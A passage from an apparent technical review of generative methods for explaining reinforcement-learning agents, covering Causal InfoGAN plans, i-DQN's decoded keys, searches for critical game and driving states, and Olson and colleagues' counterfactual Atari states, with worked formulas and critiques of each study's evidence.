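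The baselines group nearby states into clusters, record which clusters follow one another in the data, and plan through the cluster centres. A hand-written program checked whether each plan was feasible and whether a method correctly reported that no route existed. The table gives the average feasibility of the plans.

| Task | Spectral clustering | K-means | Temporal K-means | Causal InfoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
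| Tunnels | 8.75% | 12.25% | 7% | 98% |
| Door-key, key counts as 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Door-key, key counts as 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The clustering methods rely on straight-line distance, so K-means put nearby points on opposite sides of a wall in the same cluster, even though they weren't connected. K-means got every plan right and slightly beat Causal InfoGAN when having the key counted as a full unit of distance, but got none right when it counted as a tenth of a unit. Kurutach and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so we can infer little about other tasks from the margins. Still, the results show that Causal InfoGAN can learn which states are connected.

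The main test used real images of a robot moving a rope. A feasibility checker for a rope is hard to write, so Kurutach and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images one step apart from images taken from different recordings. It was right for 98 per cent of held-out pairs. A walkthrough's score is the classifier's average output over its pairs of successive images. For each of 57 combinations of start and goal, every model produced 400 walkthroughs with different noise, and only the highest-scoring one counted. This is fair to the baselines, but it measures each model's best attempt rather than its typical one. On average, Causal InfoGAN scored clearly higher than an ordinary InfoGAN and a DCGAN (a GAN built from convolutional layers), though the paper shows the scores only in a chart.

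The classifier checks realism one step at a time. The experiment could not measure whether the walkthroughs were faithful to a trained agent, because there wasn't one. The recordings came from *Combining Self-Supervised Learning and Imitation for Vision-Based Rope Manipulation* (Nair, Chen and colleagues, 2017). In about half of the 60,000 interactions, a robot picked up the rope at a random point, moved it 1 to 15 centimetres in a random direction and let go. In the rest, an early version of the paper's controller chose moves towards targets drawn at random from 50 photographs of the rope. The data are therefore not purely random, but the robot was never trained to earn a reward in either half. If a walkthrough bends the rope to the left before straightening it, we learn that the rope can move that way, but not whether a trained agent would prefer that route.

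### From walkthrough to robot

Nair and colleagues' controller is an inverse model, a network that takes the current image and the next desired image and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. A person had to supply the images between the start and the goal. With these images, the robot tied a knot in 19 of 50 attempts, compared with 11 of 50 when it received only the final image. *Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting* (Wang, Kurutach and colleagues, 2019) used Causal InfoGAN to generate the intermediate images instead.

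In the first simulation, the robot moved two blocks to their target positions in 90 per cent of 50 tasks. Reinforcement learning from images succeeded in 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the reward and the amount of data, and in at most 76 per cent when given the blocks' true positions. In another simulation, where a wall stood in the way, the inverse model alone succeeded in 45 per cent of 20 tasks. Following a generated plan raised this to 90 per cent when a program selected the plan and 95 per cent when the researchers selected it by eye, a difference of one task.

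Planning for the real rope was much harder. Straight lines in latent space tended to take the rope through obstacles, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with A* search, which explores many sampled transitions and favours those that bring the state closer to the goal. When the obstacles changed position between trials, only about 15 per cent of the plans looked physically plausible, and the robot carried out 20 per cent of those successfully, or about 3 per cent of all plans.

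Wang and colleagues argue that the method is nonetheless interpretable and safer, because an operator can inspect a plan and reject it before the robot moves. This argument is reasonable for some failures, such as a plan in which a rope breaks and rejoins elsewhere. But four out of five plausible-looking plans failed when the robot tried them, so inspection would catch many of the generator's errors but miss most of the controller's. The paper reports no test in which outside operators judged plans.

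A walkthrough does describe this robot in one respect, because the designers built its controller to follow the plan. The same would not hold for an agent trained separately. Wang and colleagues also enlarged the rope data set with 10,000 images collected by moving the rope by hand, reasoning that a rope's properties are largely independent of who or what moves it. This is a sensible way to learn about ropes, but the resulting model cannot describe the robot's own habits.

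Even if a walkthrough used real images, the planner would still choose their order. *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning* (2020) describes an earlier method that composes plans from recorded images, which guarantees realistic frames but requires a lot of new data after even a small change to the environment.

### What a model of state sequences learns

The trajectory formula from the background section multiplies the probability of the starting state by π(a|s) and P(s'|s,a) at every step. To explain the policy is to say something about π, and to explain the dynamics is to say something about P. A model trained on states alone never receives the actions, so even with unlimited data it can only learn how often each state follows another:

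M(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

The sum runs over all actions, and π and P appear in it only as a product. M therefore changes if the agent's policy changes or if the environment responds differently.

If Causal InfoGAN were trained on an agent's own runs to explain that agent, M would contain the agent's policy, but the planner would discard most of it. The discrete version treats any transition above the threshold as possible, so one that the agent makes 2 per cent of the time can count the same as one that it makes half the time. The shortest path could therefore join several rare transitions into a route that the agent has never taken in full.

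The threshold also doesn't separate outcomes the agent controls from outcomes that depend on luck. Kurutach and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example without that assumption, in which one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability and another leads to 6 or 4. The second action is better on average, 5 against 0, but a planner that searches generated sequences for the highest reward picks the first, because one of that action's sequences ends in 10. The paper was criticising other groups' sequence models, which did include actions but treated them and the states as one stream of data. A walkthrough planned in the same way could present a lucky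 outcome as one the agent can reliably produce.

### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent reaches a fork and chooses left with probability p. The road is slippery, so the chosen direction succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the agent ends up on the other road. The agent can go left by choosing left and not slipping, or by choosing right and slipping:

P(goes left) = p·q + (1−p)·(1−q)

| Chooses left (p) | Choice succeeds (q) | Goes left |
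|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The top three rows share the same road, so they differ only because of the agents. But an agent that chooses left 82 per cent of the time on a dry road produces the same figure, 0.82, as one that chooses left 90 per cent of the time on the slippery road. So does the agent in the last row, which nearly always chooses right but has steering that usually reverses its choice. A million recordings would give a more precise estimate of that figure without distinguishing the three cases.

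The difference matters when the environment changes. If engineers dried the road and fixed the steering, the three agents that had gone left equally often would go left 90, 82 and 10 per cent of the time. Someone who had seen only generated state sequences would have no basis for predicting which agent would have which rate.

States alone are sometimes enough. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, compared imitation with and without access to the expert's actions, assuming that the imitator and the expert face the same dynamics. They proved that

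KL(actions given state changes) = KL(state–action pairs) − KL(state changes)

where each KL is the divergence between the imitator's distribution and the expert's. The left-hand side is what an imitator can still get wrong after matching the expert's state changes perfectly. It is zero if different actions in a state always lead to different next states, because each state change then reveals its action. At the fork this fails, since either choice can lead to either road.

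*On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that the gap nearly disappears in robot tasks that are deterministic or have bounded randomness. In general, though, determinism alone does not close the gap, because different actions can have the same result. If the Space Invaders ship is already against the left edge of the screen, "left" and "stay" may produce the same next image every time. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot hand with spare joints, where many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

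### Separating the policy from the dynamics

Recorded actions remove the ambiguity. Suppose a log of 1,000 passes through the fork contains 900 left commands, of which 810 succeeded, and 100 right commands, of which 90 succeeded. The agent went left 820 times, but the log shows that it chose left 90 per cent of the time and that one command in ten failed. *CausalXRL* (2026) trains its explanatory model on such data, using the states and actions from 200 episodes by a trained agent. It claims only that the model is faithful to the agent's behaviour on such trajectories, not that it recovers the network's internal reasoning. Villaflor and colleagues used recorded actions to train two VAEs, one for the policy and one for the world, so that their planner could look for actions that work well even when other drivers behave badly.

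If the policy network is available, an engineer can give it the image of the fork and read off a probability of 0.9 for left, but this gives no information about the slippery road. To measure the road's effect, the engineer can intervene by overriding the agent and commanding left many times, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Together with the observed 0.82, this success rate also gives the policy, since p = (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Nair and colleagues' random pokes were also interventions, and they recorded the action each time, so their data could support a good model of the rope's dynamics.

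When nobody recorded the actions, researchers can try to infer them from the state changes, but the inference itself depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues write the probability of an action given a state change as

P(a|s,s') = π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) · P(s'|s,b)

When a random agent goes left at the slippery fork, the probability that it chose left is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. For an agent that chooses left 20 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If an engineer trained an inverse model on random driving and used it to label recordings of this second agent, the agent would be labelled as choosing left about 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 31 per cent of the time, rather than 20 per cent.

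Latent action models go further and infer the actions from video without a list of the possible actions. They learn a code for each change between frames, so that the first frame and the code together predict the second. At the fork, two codes would be enough, one for each road. The model would predict perfectly and use the "left" code 82 per cent of the time, because the codes would describe what happened and not what the agent chose.

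Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that a version of this approach can recover the true actions, though not their names, under certain conditions. The dynamics must be deterministic and continuous, different actions must have different effects, and there must be at least as many codes as actions. The states in which the agent takes each action must also form a connected region that overlaps with the region for every other action. Lachapelle notes that the approach can fail when the policy is deterministic. If the agent always does the same thing in a given state, the next frame is predictable from the current one, and the model can ignore the code. Many trained agents are close to deterministic, so they are difficult to study with this method.

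Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, reached a compatible result for a simplified linear model, in which each change between frames is the agent's effect plus outside noise. When both are unrelated to the current frame, the codes capture the largest components of their sum, whatever the source, so in a video of a robot in front of a busy street they could capture the traffic. They found that more random behaviour in the data helps the codes capture the agent's actions, as does training the model to predict some known actions. Random behaviour therefore helps a model learn what the controls do, but a recording of it doesn't show the habits of a trained agent, which an explanation of that agent should describe.

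Work from 2026 still treats this as an open problem. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) cites methods that use a few action labels to reduce the effect of outside noise. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a code represents control, and recommends using a small labelled set or paired interventions to identify which changes the agent causes.

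### When a user needs the dynamics

Some questions about an agent are about its environment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* puts methods that make the transition function or the reward readable in their own category. A walkthrough can directly answer one such question, whether a state is reachable. In the earlier Space Invaders example, the ship never enters the right-hand third of the screen, either because of its policy or because of a fault in the game. A feasible walkthrough into that area would rule out the fault. If the planner found no route, a fault would be more likely, provided that the training data included real attempts to go there. The agent's own runs would not be enough as training data, because the ship never enters that area under either explanation.

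Users may also want to know what an action leads to. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) learned a causal model of how an agent's actions influence its environment and used it to generate explanations. These did better than two baseline kinds of explanation in their evaluation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing trace chains of effects from an action through the environment to the reward, without needing to know the causal structure in advance. Such a chain might show that moving the ship under a barrier now keeps it alive to score later.

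The chain gives a good reason for the move, but something else may have caused it. The agent's network might respond to the barrier's colour and send the agent there even when no shots are falling. To find out, an engineer would have to change the colour or remove the shots and see whether the agent still moves to the barrier.

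## From 2019: reconstructed and synthesised states

Causal InfoGAN's walkthroughs could not describe a trained agent because they were generated without one. To explain an agent, a generator must be connected to the agent's network in some way. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018; published 2019) built an agent with a decoder that reconstructs the game screen from the agent's internal representation. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) left the agent unchanged and searched for new screens that would make it respond in a chosen way.

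### An agent with a built-in decoder

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q(s,a) for every action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Convolutional layers compress the last few screens into a list of numbers, the embedding h(s), and further layers turn the embedding into Q-values. Annasamy and Sycara's version, i-DQN, replaces those further layers with a table that a person can inspect. The table has 20 entries for each action, and each entry pairs a key with a value. The key is a learned list of 256 numbers, the same length as the embedding. The value is a number between −25 and 25, which the program draws at random before training and never changes.

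To estimate Q for an action, the network compares the embedding with each of that action's keys k and turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(h(s)·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h(s)·kⱼ)

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ

Suppose only three keys for "right" get any weight, with values of −20, 5 and 25 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then Q is −2 + 1 + 17.5 = 16.5. Each key becomes the centre of a cluster of states in which the agent expects roughly the key's value from that action.

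Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

- The Bellman error (weight 1) is the squared gap between Q(s,a) and the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state.
- The distributional error (weight 1) applies the same consistency check to all the weights w, and not just to the average they produce.
- The reconstruction error (weight 0.05) is half the squared difference between the screen and the decoder's version of it, rebuilt from h(s).
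- The diversity error (weight 0.01) pushes different states towards different keys, because the network may otherwise use only a few of them.

After training, passing a key through the decoder produces an image of, for example, "states where going right is worth 25". Annasamy and Sycara call this a global explanation because it does not depend on any particular screen. For Ms Pacman, the decoded keys showed yellow blobs in many parts of the maze. They interpreted the blobs as remembered positions of Ms Pacman, meaning that the agent goes right, and values that move at 25, whenever she is in one of them. For Space Invaders, the images seemed to show specific arrangements of the ship and the aliens from training.

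To test how well the images matched the agent's decisions, the researchers compared the current screen with every decoded key, used those similarities instead of the usual weights to choose an action, and recorded how often it matched the agent's own choice. The best agreement in Ms Pacman was 31 per cent. Choosing at random among the nine actions would agree 11 per cent of the time. But three actions made up nearly 65 per cent of the agent's moves, so if the test runs had similar proportions, always choosing the most common action would agree at least 21 per cent of the time. The decoder may explain some of the disagreement, because it was trained only on embeddings of real screens and never on keys.

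Better evidence of memorisation came from altered games. In Ms Pacman, Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of aliens. When the triangle was upside down, the agent tried to shoot from the left again and failed. Annasamy and Sycara also merged four Ms Pacman training screens into one by keeping the highest value of each pixel. The agent responded strongly with all four of the actions they examined, and heat maps for those actions highlighted almost the same regions as in the original screens. The agent had apparently learned to associate places with actions, without relating Ms Pacman to the pellets or ghosts around her.

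The decoded keys suggested what to test, and the agent's behaviour in the altered games supported the suspicion. The paper also shows that an ordinary double DQN, which has no keys or decoder, fails in a similar way. The new architecture is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

When Annasamy and Sycara raised the decoder's reconstruction weight to 0.5 or 5, the images became clearer but the Ms Pacman score fell by about 45 per cent. The agent also has to train with this architecture from the start, so i-DQN can't explain a network that is already trained.

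### What a reconstruction can prove

If a decoder redraws a falling shot in the right place on screens it was not trained on, the embedding must contain information that reveals the shot's position, because the embedding is the decoder's only input. This reasoning works only for details that vary. If the barriers in a game never move or break, the decoder can learn to draw them every time, even from an embedding that contains no information about the screen.

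Even so, the agent might not use the shot's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, notes that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. In i-DQN, the reconstruction error trains the encoder as well as the decoder, so the embedding may also keep a detail only because the decoder needs it to redraw the screen.

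Researchers who study language models face the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation, and reviews studies that instead remove a property from the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a suitable control, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions from the representation. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), switching off features that a probe shared with the model changed the model's output much more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe used.

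An experimenter could do the same with the ship by removing the directions in the embedding that reveal the shot's position. If the ship then stops dodging, but still dodges when random directions are removed instead, the agent was using that information.

A missing detail is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a failed probe as weak evidence of absence, and training on pixel error puts even less pressure on a decoder to recover a shot that covers four pixels. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), the decoder's picture of the same screen became more accurate as it trained, even though the embeddings stayed frozen, so the early errors came from the decoder. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that i-DQN's embedding had not captured the extra pellet, but a decoded image without the pellet would not have confirmed this.

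Comparing encoders can help show whether a flaw in a reconstruction comes from the encoder or the decoder. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained encoders on images of a triangle that moved and turned. The triangle behaved the same way each time, but the model received different parts of its motion as actions. They then froze each encoder and trained a decoder on its embeddings. When the actions covered only the triangle's position, the decoder drew a blurred, roughly symmetrical blob in the right place. When they also covered its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The blur was probably due to the encoder, since a decoder could draw the orientation when the embedding contained it.

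### A comparison that left out the agents' networks

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) compared five agents in CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Two were standard agents, one trained with DQN and the other with PPO. The other three (ICM, RND and Transformer-RND) received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or hard-to-predict states.

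Pandey trained a separate VAE, with a latent code of 32 numbers, on screens collected from each agent. The reconstructed screens looked sharp for ICM and Transformer-RND but blurry for the DQN. Pandey took the sharpness as a sign of "strong internal state representations" and the blur as a sign of "underdeveloped or noisy latent encodings".

This conclusion does not follow, because the VAEs were not trained on anything from inside the agents. Each VAE used its own encoder to turn pixels into codes, so the codes are not the agent's representations. If a person had played CoinRun and seen the same screens as the DQN, training would have produced the same VAE, so its blurry reconstructions are not evidence about the DQN's internal representations. Nor are the paper's clustering scores, which also come from the VAE codes. Pandey's heat maps, by contrast, did use the agents' networks.

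The blur could have several other causes. The agents visited different parts of the game, so some collections may have been harder to compress than others. But variety alone does not obviously explain the blur. The DQN's trajectories had the lowest entropy of the five (3.73, compared with 4.91 for ICM), and if that means its screens were less varied, they should probably be easier to rebuild. Chance differences between training runs could also matter. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because Pandey judged sharpness by eye and did not report reconstruction errors.

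To settle this, an experimenter could freeze all five agents, give them the same new screens, and record the activations of a comparable layer in each. Decoders with the same design and training could then reconstruct the screens from those activations. With several training runs per agent, consistent differences in reconstruction error would reflect what information about the screens the agents' networks had kept.

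The comparison would also need an untrained network, like the randomly weighted one that *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) used as a baseline. Even random convolutional layers can preserve much of an image, so a sharp picture is little evidence of what an agent has learned unless it is better than the untrained network's. A blurry picture doesn't necessarily mean the agent is bad, because an agent could discard the scenery, keep only the obstacles and the coin, and play very well.

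*Understanding RL Vision* also examined an agent that plays CoinRun, but analysed the agent's own hidden layer. It traced the agent's predictions of success and failure to features in that layer, some of which detected objects in the game.

### Searching for screens with a chosen effect

Rupprecht and colleagues wanted to see the situations that an existing agent treats as dangerous, promising or critical. They tried starting from random pixels and adjusting them until the agent responded as desired. Even with several standard ways of keeping the image smooth, the results didn't look like game screens when the agent responded strongly. They therefore trained a generative model on 10,000 frames of the agent's play, with one action in ten chosen at random, and searched only among the images that this model could produce.

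The model resembles a VAE, and its training loss has three parts:

L(s) = Lₚ(s) + η·Lₐ(s) + λ·KL

The last part is the usual VAE penalty, which keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. Lₚ is the squared reconstruction error, with each pixel weighted by how sensitive the agent's output is to it. This helps with small details like the four-pixel shot in the background section, which has only 0.04 per cent of the weight in an ordinary reconstruction error. If those four pixels account for 20 per cent of the agent's total sensitivity, their weight is 500 times higher. Lₐ compares the agent's outputs A, such as its Q-values, on the real screen s and the rebuilt screen ŝ:

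Lₐ(s) = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²

Rupprecht and colleagues tested the model by letting agents play while seeing only rebuilt screens. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real screens | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Screens rebuilt by an ordinary VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Screens rebuilt using Lₚ without Lₐ | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Screens rebuilt using the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

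In Pong, the ordinary VAE mostly left out the ball, and training with the full loss restored the agent's whole score. In Q*bert, the agent still lost more than half its points, so the rebuilt screens were missing something it needed. A good score doesn't guarantee that people would see what the agent responds to, because Lₐ favours any image that produces the right output, including one with faint patterns that a viewer would overlook.

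The user next chooses a target. Several of the paper's targets use a soft maximum of the Q-values q₁, q₂ and so on:

softmax(q) = Σ qᵢ·exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

This is an average that gives most weight to the largest values, especially when β is large. Unlike a plain maximum, it changes smoothly, which suits gradient descent. Reversing the sign of β gives a soft minimum.

- T⁻ is the soft maximum. Making it small finds states where even the best action looks bad.
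- T⁺ is the soft minimum. Making it large finds states where even the worst action looks good.
- T± is the soft maximum minus the soft minimum. Making it large finds states where the choice of action matters a lot.

Other targets raise the value of a single action, such as braking, or the sum of all the Q-values.

In the background section's example, moving left was worth 60 points to the ship and staying put was worth 5. For these two actions and β = 0.1, the soft maximum is 59.8 and the soft minimum is 5.2, so T± is 54.6. HIGHLIGHTS would give the state almost the same importance, 55. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, Rupprecht and colleagues' search can also consider states that were never recorded.

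The search minimises

E(x) = T(agent's outputs on the decoded screen) + α·R(x)

where x is a latent code, and R is a penalty for moving away from the normal distribution that the decoder knows. Targets that should be large, such as T⁺ and T±, need a minus sign here, which the paper's formulas leave out. The program repeats four steps:

1. Decode x, which starts as a random code, into a screen.
2. Give the screen to the agent and read its outputs.
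3. Compute E and trace its gradient back through the agent and the decoder to x.
4. Change x slightly to lower E, leaving both networks as they are.

The result shows what the agent expects, which may be wrong. A T⁺ screen has high Q-values for every action, even if the agent would lose a moment later. Researchers can't continue the game from the screen to check, because it is an image and not a saved game. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore had to check their findings in other ways.

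### Flaws in a game agent and a driving agent

In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for screens in which the agent gave a high value to each action in turn. Many of these screens showed very little oxygen, including some for actions other than "up", the only sensible action at that point. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. When they then ran the agent several times, it mostly died of suffocation, not from collisions.

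That check supports the conclusion, but it also shows that someone could have found the flaw by watching the agent die. Rupprecht and colleagues accept that the 10,000 training frames would have revealed it too, but argue that looking at a handful of generated screens is much easier. They did not measure how long either method takes.

The researchers ran the driving experiments in a simulator they had built. One agent had learned to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. Screens that made it favour braking mostly showed cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which suggested that the agent sometimes braked for no reason. In a second experiment, they trained an agent in a town where pedestrians crossed carefully, then used T⁻ to generate situations in which it expected little reward. The 16 examples in the paper suggested that it paid attention to other cars and traffic lights. None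 of the generated states showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise this danger. The agent ran people over when the researchers moved it to a town where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones.

The agent's behaviour in the second town confirms that it was dangerous, but the missing collisions are weaker evidence than they seem. If the generator was trained on the agent's drives in the careful town, its data contained few frames with a person in front of a moving car, and it may have been unable to generate one. The training loss could make this worse. If the agent's output is insensitive to pedestrians, Lₚ gives their pixels little weight, and Lₐ barely changes when they disappear. Giving the agent a real frame with a person in the car's path and reading its expected reward would be a simple check. Rupprecht and colleagues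 also don't report how often the agent hit people, or how an agent trained with distracted pedestrians would have done.

They measured whether the generated screens were new by comparing each one with the closest frame in the training set. In 73 per cent of cases, more than a fifth of the pixels differed noticeably. The generator was therefore not just copying its data, but a blurred or impossible screen would also count as new by this measure.

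The search also does not show how often a situation would arise in practice. Later safety-testing research has tried to measure this with diffusion models, which build a sample by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that more than 66 per cent of its samples led to failures, even in problems where failures are rare, such as a simulated lunar lander. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also compared its generated failures with those from ordinary simulation. In one traffic scenario, its diffusion model covered the real range of failures better than an older search method, scoring 0.43 against 0.24. The older method produced too many failures that would rarely happen.

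In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues extended Rupprecht and colleagues' search from single screens to sequences, such as those in which the agent's expected reward rises or falls.

Annasamy and Sycara, Rupprecht and colleagues, and Pandey did not test their images on other people. Annasamy and Sycara decided for themselves that the yellow blobs were Ms Pacman, and Pandey decided which screens were sharp. Rupprecht and colleagues wrote that a human can interpret their images, but they interpreted the images themselves, and they had also designed the town with careful pedestrians. A fairer test would be to show outsiders T⁻ images from two driving agents, one trained with careful pedestrians and one with distracted pedestrians, and ask them which agent is more likely to hit someone.

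## 2019 to 2021: generated counterfactual states and the first tests on people

Rupprecht and colleagues' search could return a screen from anywhere in the game that made the agent respond in the chosen way. Someone watching a replay often has a narrower question, such as why the ship just moved left instead of right. That question can be answered with a counterfactual state, which is a copy of the screen changed as little as possible so that the agent would have moved right.

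*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Olson and colleagues with the first method for generating counterfactual states for reinforcement-learning agents. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and reported a test on 30 people, and the 2021 paper added a second test, on 60. Olson and colleagues intended the method for acceptance testing, in which a person would watch an agent play before relying on it, stop at important moments and ask for counterfactual states to check that the agent responds to the right things on the screen.

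### Removing the action from the encoding

The method explains a trained agent and needs access to the internals of its network. Olson and colleagues call the network's early layers A and its final layer π. A turns the last four screens, s, into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), which π turns into action probabilities. They let the agent play for 40 million steps, taking a random action about a fifth of the time, and recorded each screen with the agent's action probabilities.

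Two new networks then learn to rebuild these screens. An encoder E compresses a screen into 16 numbers, and a generator G combines those numbers with the agent's probabilities:

L_AE = average of ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖²

Keeping E(s) and later swapping in different probabilities is meant to make G generate the same scene as it might look if the agent were about to move right. This loss alone is not enough, because E(s) can contain all the information required to reconstruct the scene. G's output could then be independent of the probabilities, so swapping them would have no effect.

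Olson and colleagues therefore train E to leave out whatever reveals the action. The technique comes from *Fader Networks* (2017), which used it to change chosen attributes of natural images. A discriminator D receives E(s) and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities:

L_D = average of ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖²

At the same time, E trains to make D's predictions as uncertain as possible, as measured by their entropy H:

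L_Adv = −λ · average of H(D(E(s)))

In the background section's example, a shot is falling towards the ship and the agent gives left a probability of 0.8, right 0.15 and the other two actions 0.025 each. If E(s) includes the shot's position, D can learn to predict these probabilities, which have an entropy of 0.65 nats. If E(s) omits the shot and D can only give each action 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats. With λ = 20, the value in the 2019 paper, omitting the shot lowers the adversarial loss by almost 15. G can still draw the shot in roughly the right place, because a high probability of moving left is a clue to where it is.

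The adversarial loss is closely related to InfoGAN's. Under squared error, the best D outputs the average action probabilities over all screens that share an encoding. The average entropy of those outputs is H(a|E(s)), the uncertainty about the action that remains once E(s) is known. The recordings fix H(a), so raising H(a|E(s)) lowers the mutual information between the action and the encoding. InfoGAN maximises mutual information to make a code visible in the generated item, whereas this loss minimises it so that G must get information about the action from somewhere else.

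The argument assumes an ideal D. The real D has only two fully connected layers, while G is much deeper. If D fails to detect a trace of the action in E(s), G may still use it and give the swapped probabilities less weight.

If λ is too small, G relies on E(s) and the picture barely changes, but if λ is too large, E(s) loses so much information that G produces unrealistic screens.

### A smoother space for the agent's internal states

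To choose the probabilities to give G, Olson and colleagues look for a nearby internal state of the agent that favours moving right, and use the probabilities that this state produces. They avoid simply setting "right" to 1 and everything else to 0, because the agent rarely produces such a list and G produces worse pictures when its input is unlike anything in training.

Searching directly among the 256-number lists z is risky because that space has holes, as in an ordinary autoencoder. Olson and colleagues therefore train a Wasserstein autoencoder, a type of model that Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, had proposed. Its encoder E_w compresses z to 128 numbers, z_w, and its decoder D_w rebuilds z from them:

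L_WAE = average of ‖D_w(E_w(z)) − z‖² + MMD

This autoencoder never handles a picture, only the agent's internal numbers. The second term, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far the encoded states, taken together, are from a chosen prior distribution. It compares average similarities within and between two samples:

MMD² = (average similarity among encoded points) + (average similarity among prior points) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

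Suppose the similarity of x and y is 1/(1 + (x − y)²), and the prior consists of two equally likely points, −1 and 1. If the encoder puts every state at 0, the average similarity is 1 between encoded states, 0.6 between prior points and 0.5 between encoded states and prior points, so MMD² is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the encoder puts half the states at −1 and half at 1, all three averages are 0.6 and the penalty is 0.

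*On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2018) contrasts the Wasserstein auto-encoder with the VAE, whose penalty constrains the encoding of each input separately. The Wasserstein penalty constrains only the overall distribution of encodings, so the encoder can place each state precisely and there is less pressure for different states to overlap.

Olson and colleagues also expect this kind of autoencoder to keep similar states close together, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because neither part of it measures distances between states. This matters because the search uses distance in z_w to define a small change.

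### The search for a different action

Ideally, the search would find the point z_w* closest to the current state's code, on the condition that the agent's most probable action there is the counterfactual action a'. Gradient descent cannot easily handle such a condition, so Olson and colleagues minimise a relaxed version:

‖z_w* − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w*), a'))

The first term keeps the point close to where it started. The second falls as a' becomes more probable. Generating a counterfactual state then takes four steps:

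1. Pass the current screen through the agent and then through E_w to get the starting point.
2. Move that point by gradient descent on the relaxed objective, leaving all the networks unchanged.
3. Decode the final point with D_w and apply π to get new action probabilities.
4. Give G the new probabilities together with the original E(s).

The relaxed objective can go wrong even in one dimension. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the paper. The current state is at z = 0, there are two actions, and

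π(a') = sigmoid(4(z − 1))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The agent switches to a' at z = 1, so the smallest change that works is a move of 1. The search minimises z² + log(1 − π(a')).

| z | π(a') | z² | log(1 − π(a')) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.002 | −0.021 | −0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.25 | −0.127 | 0.123 |
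| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| 1.5 | 0.881 | 2.25 | −2.127 | 0.123 |
| 1.96 | 0.979 | 3.83 | −3.85 | −0.020 |

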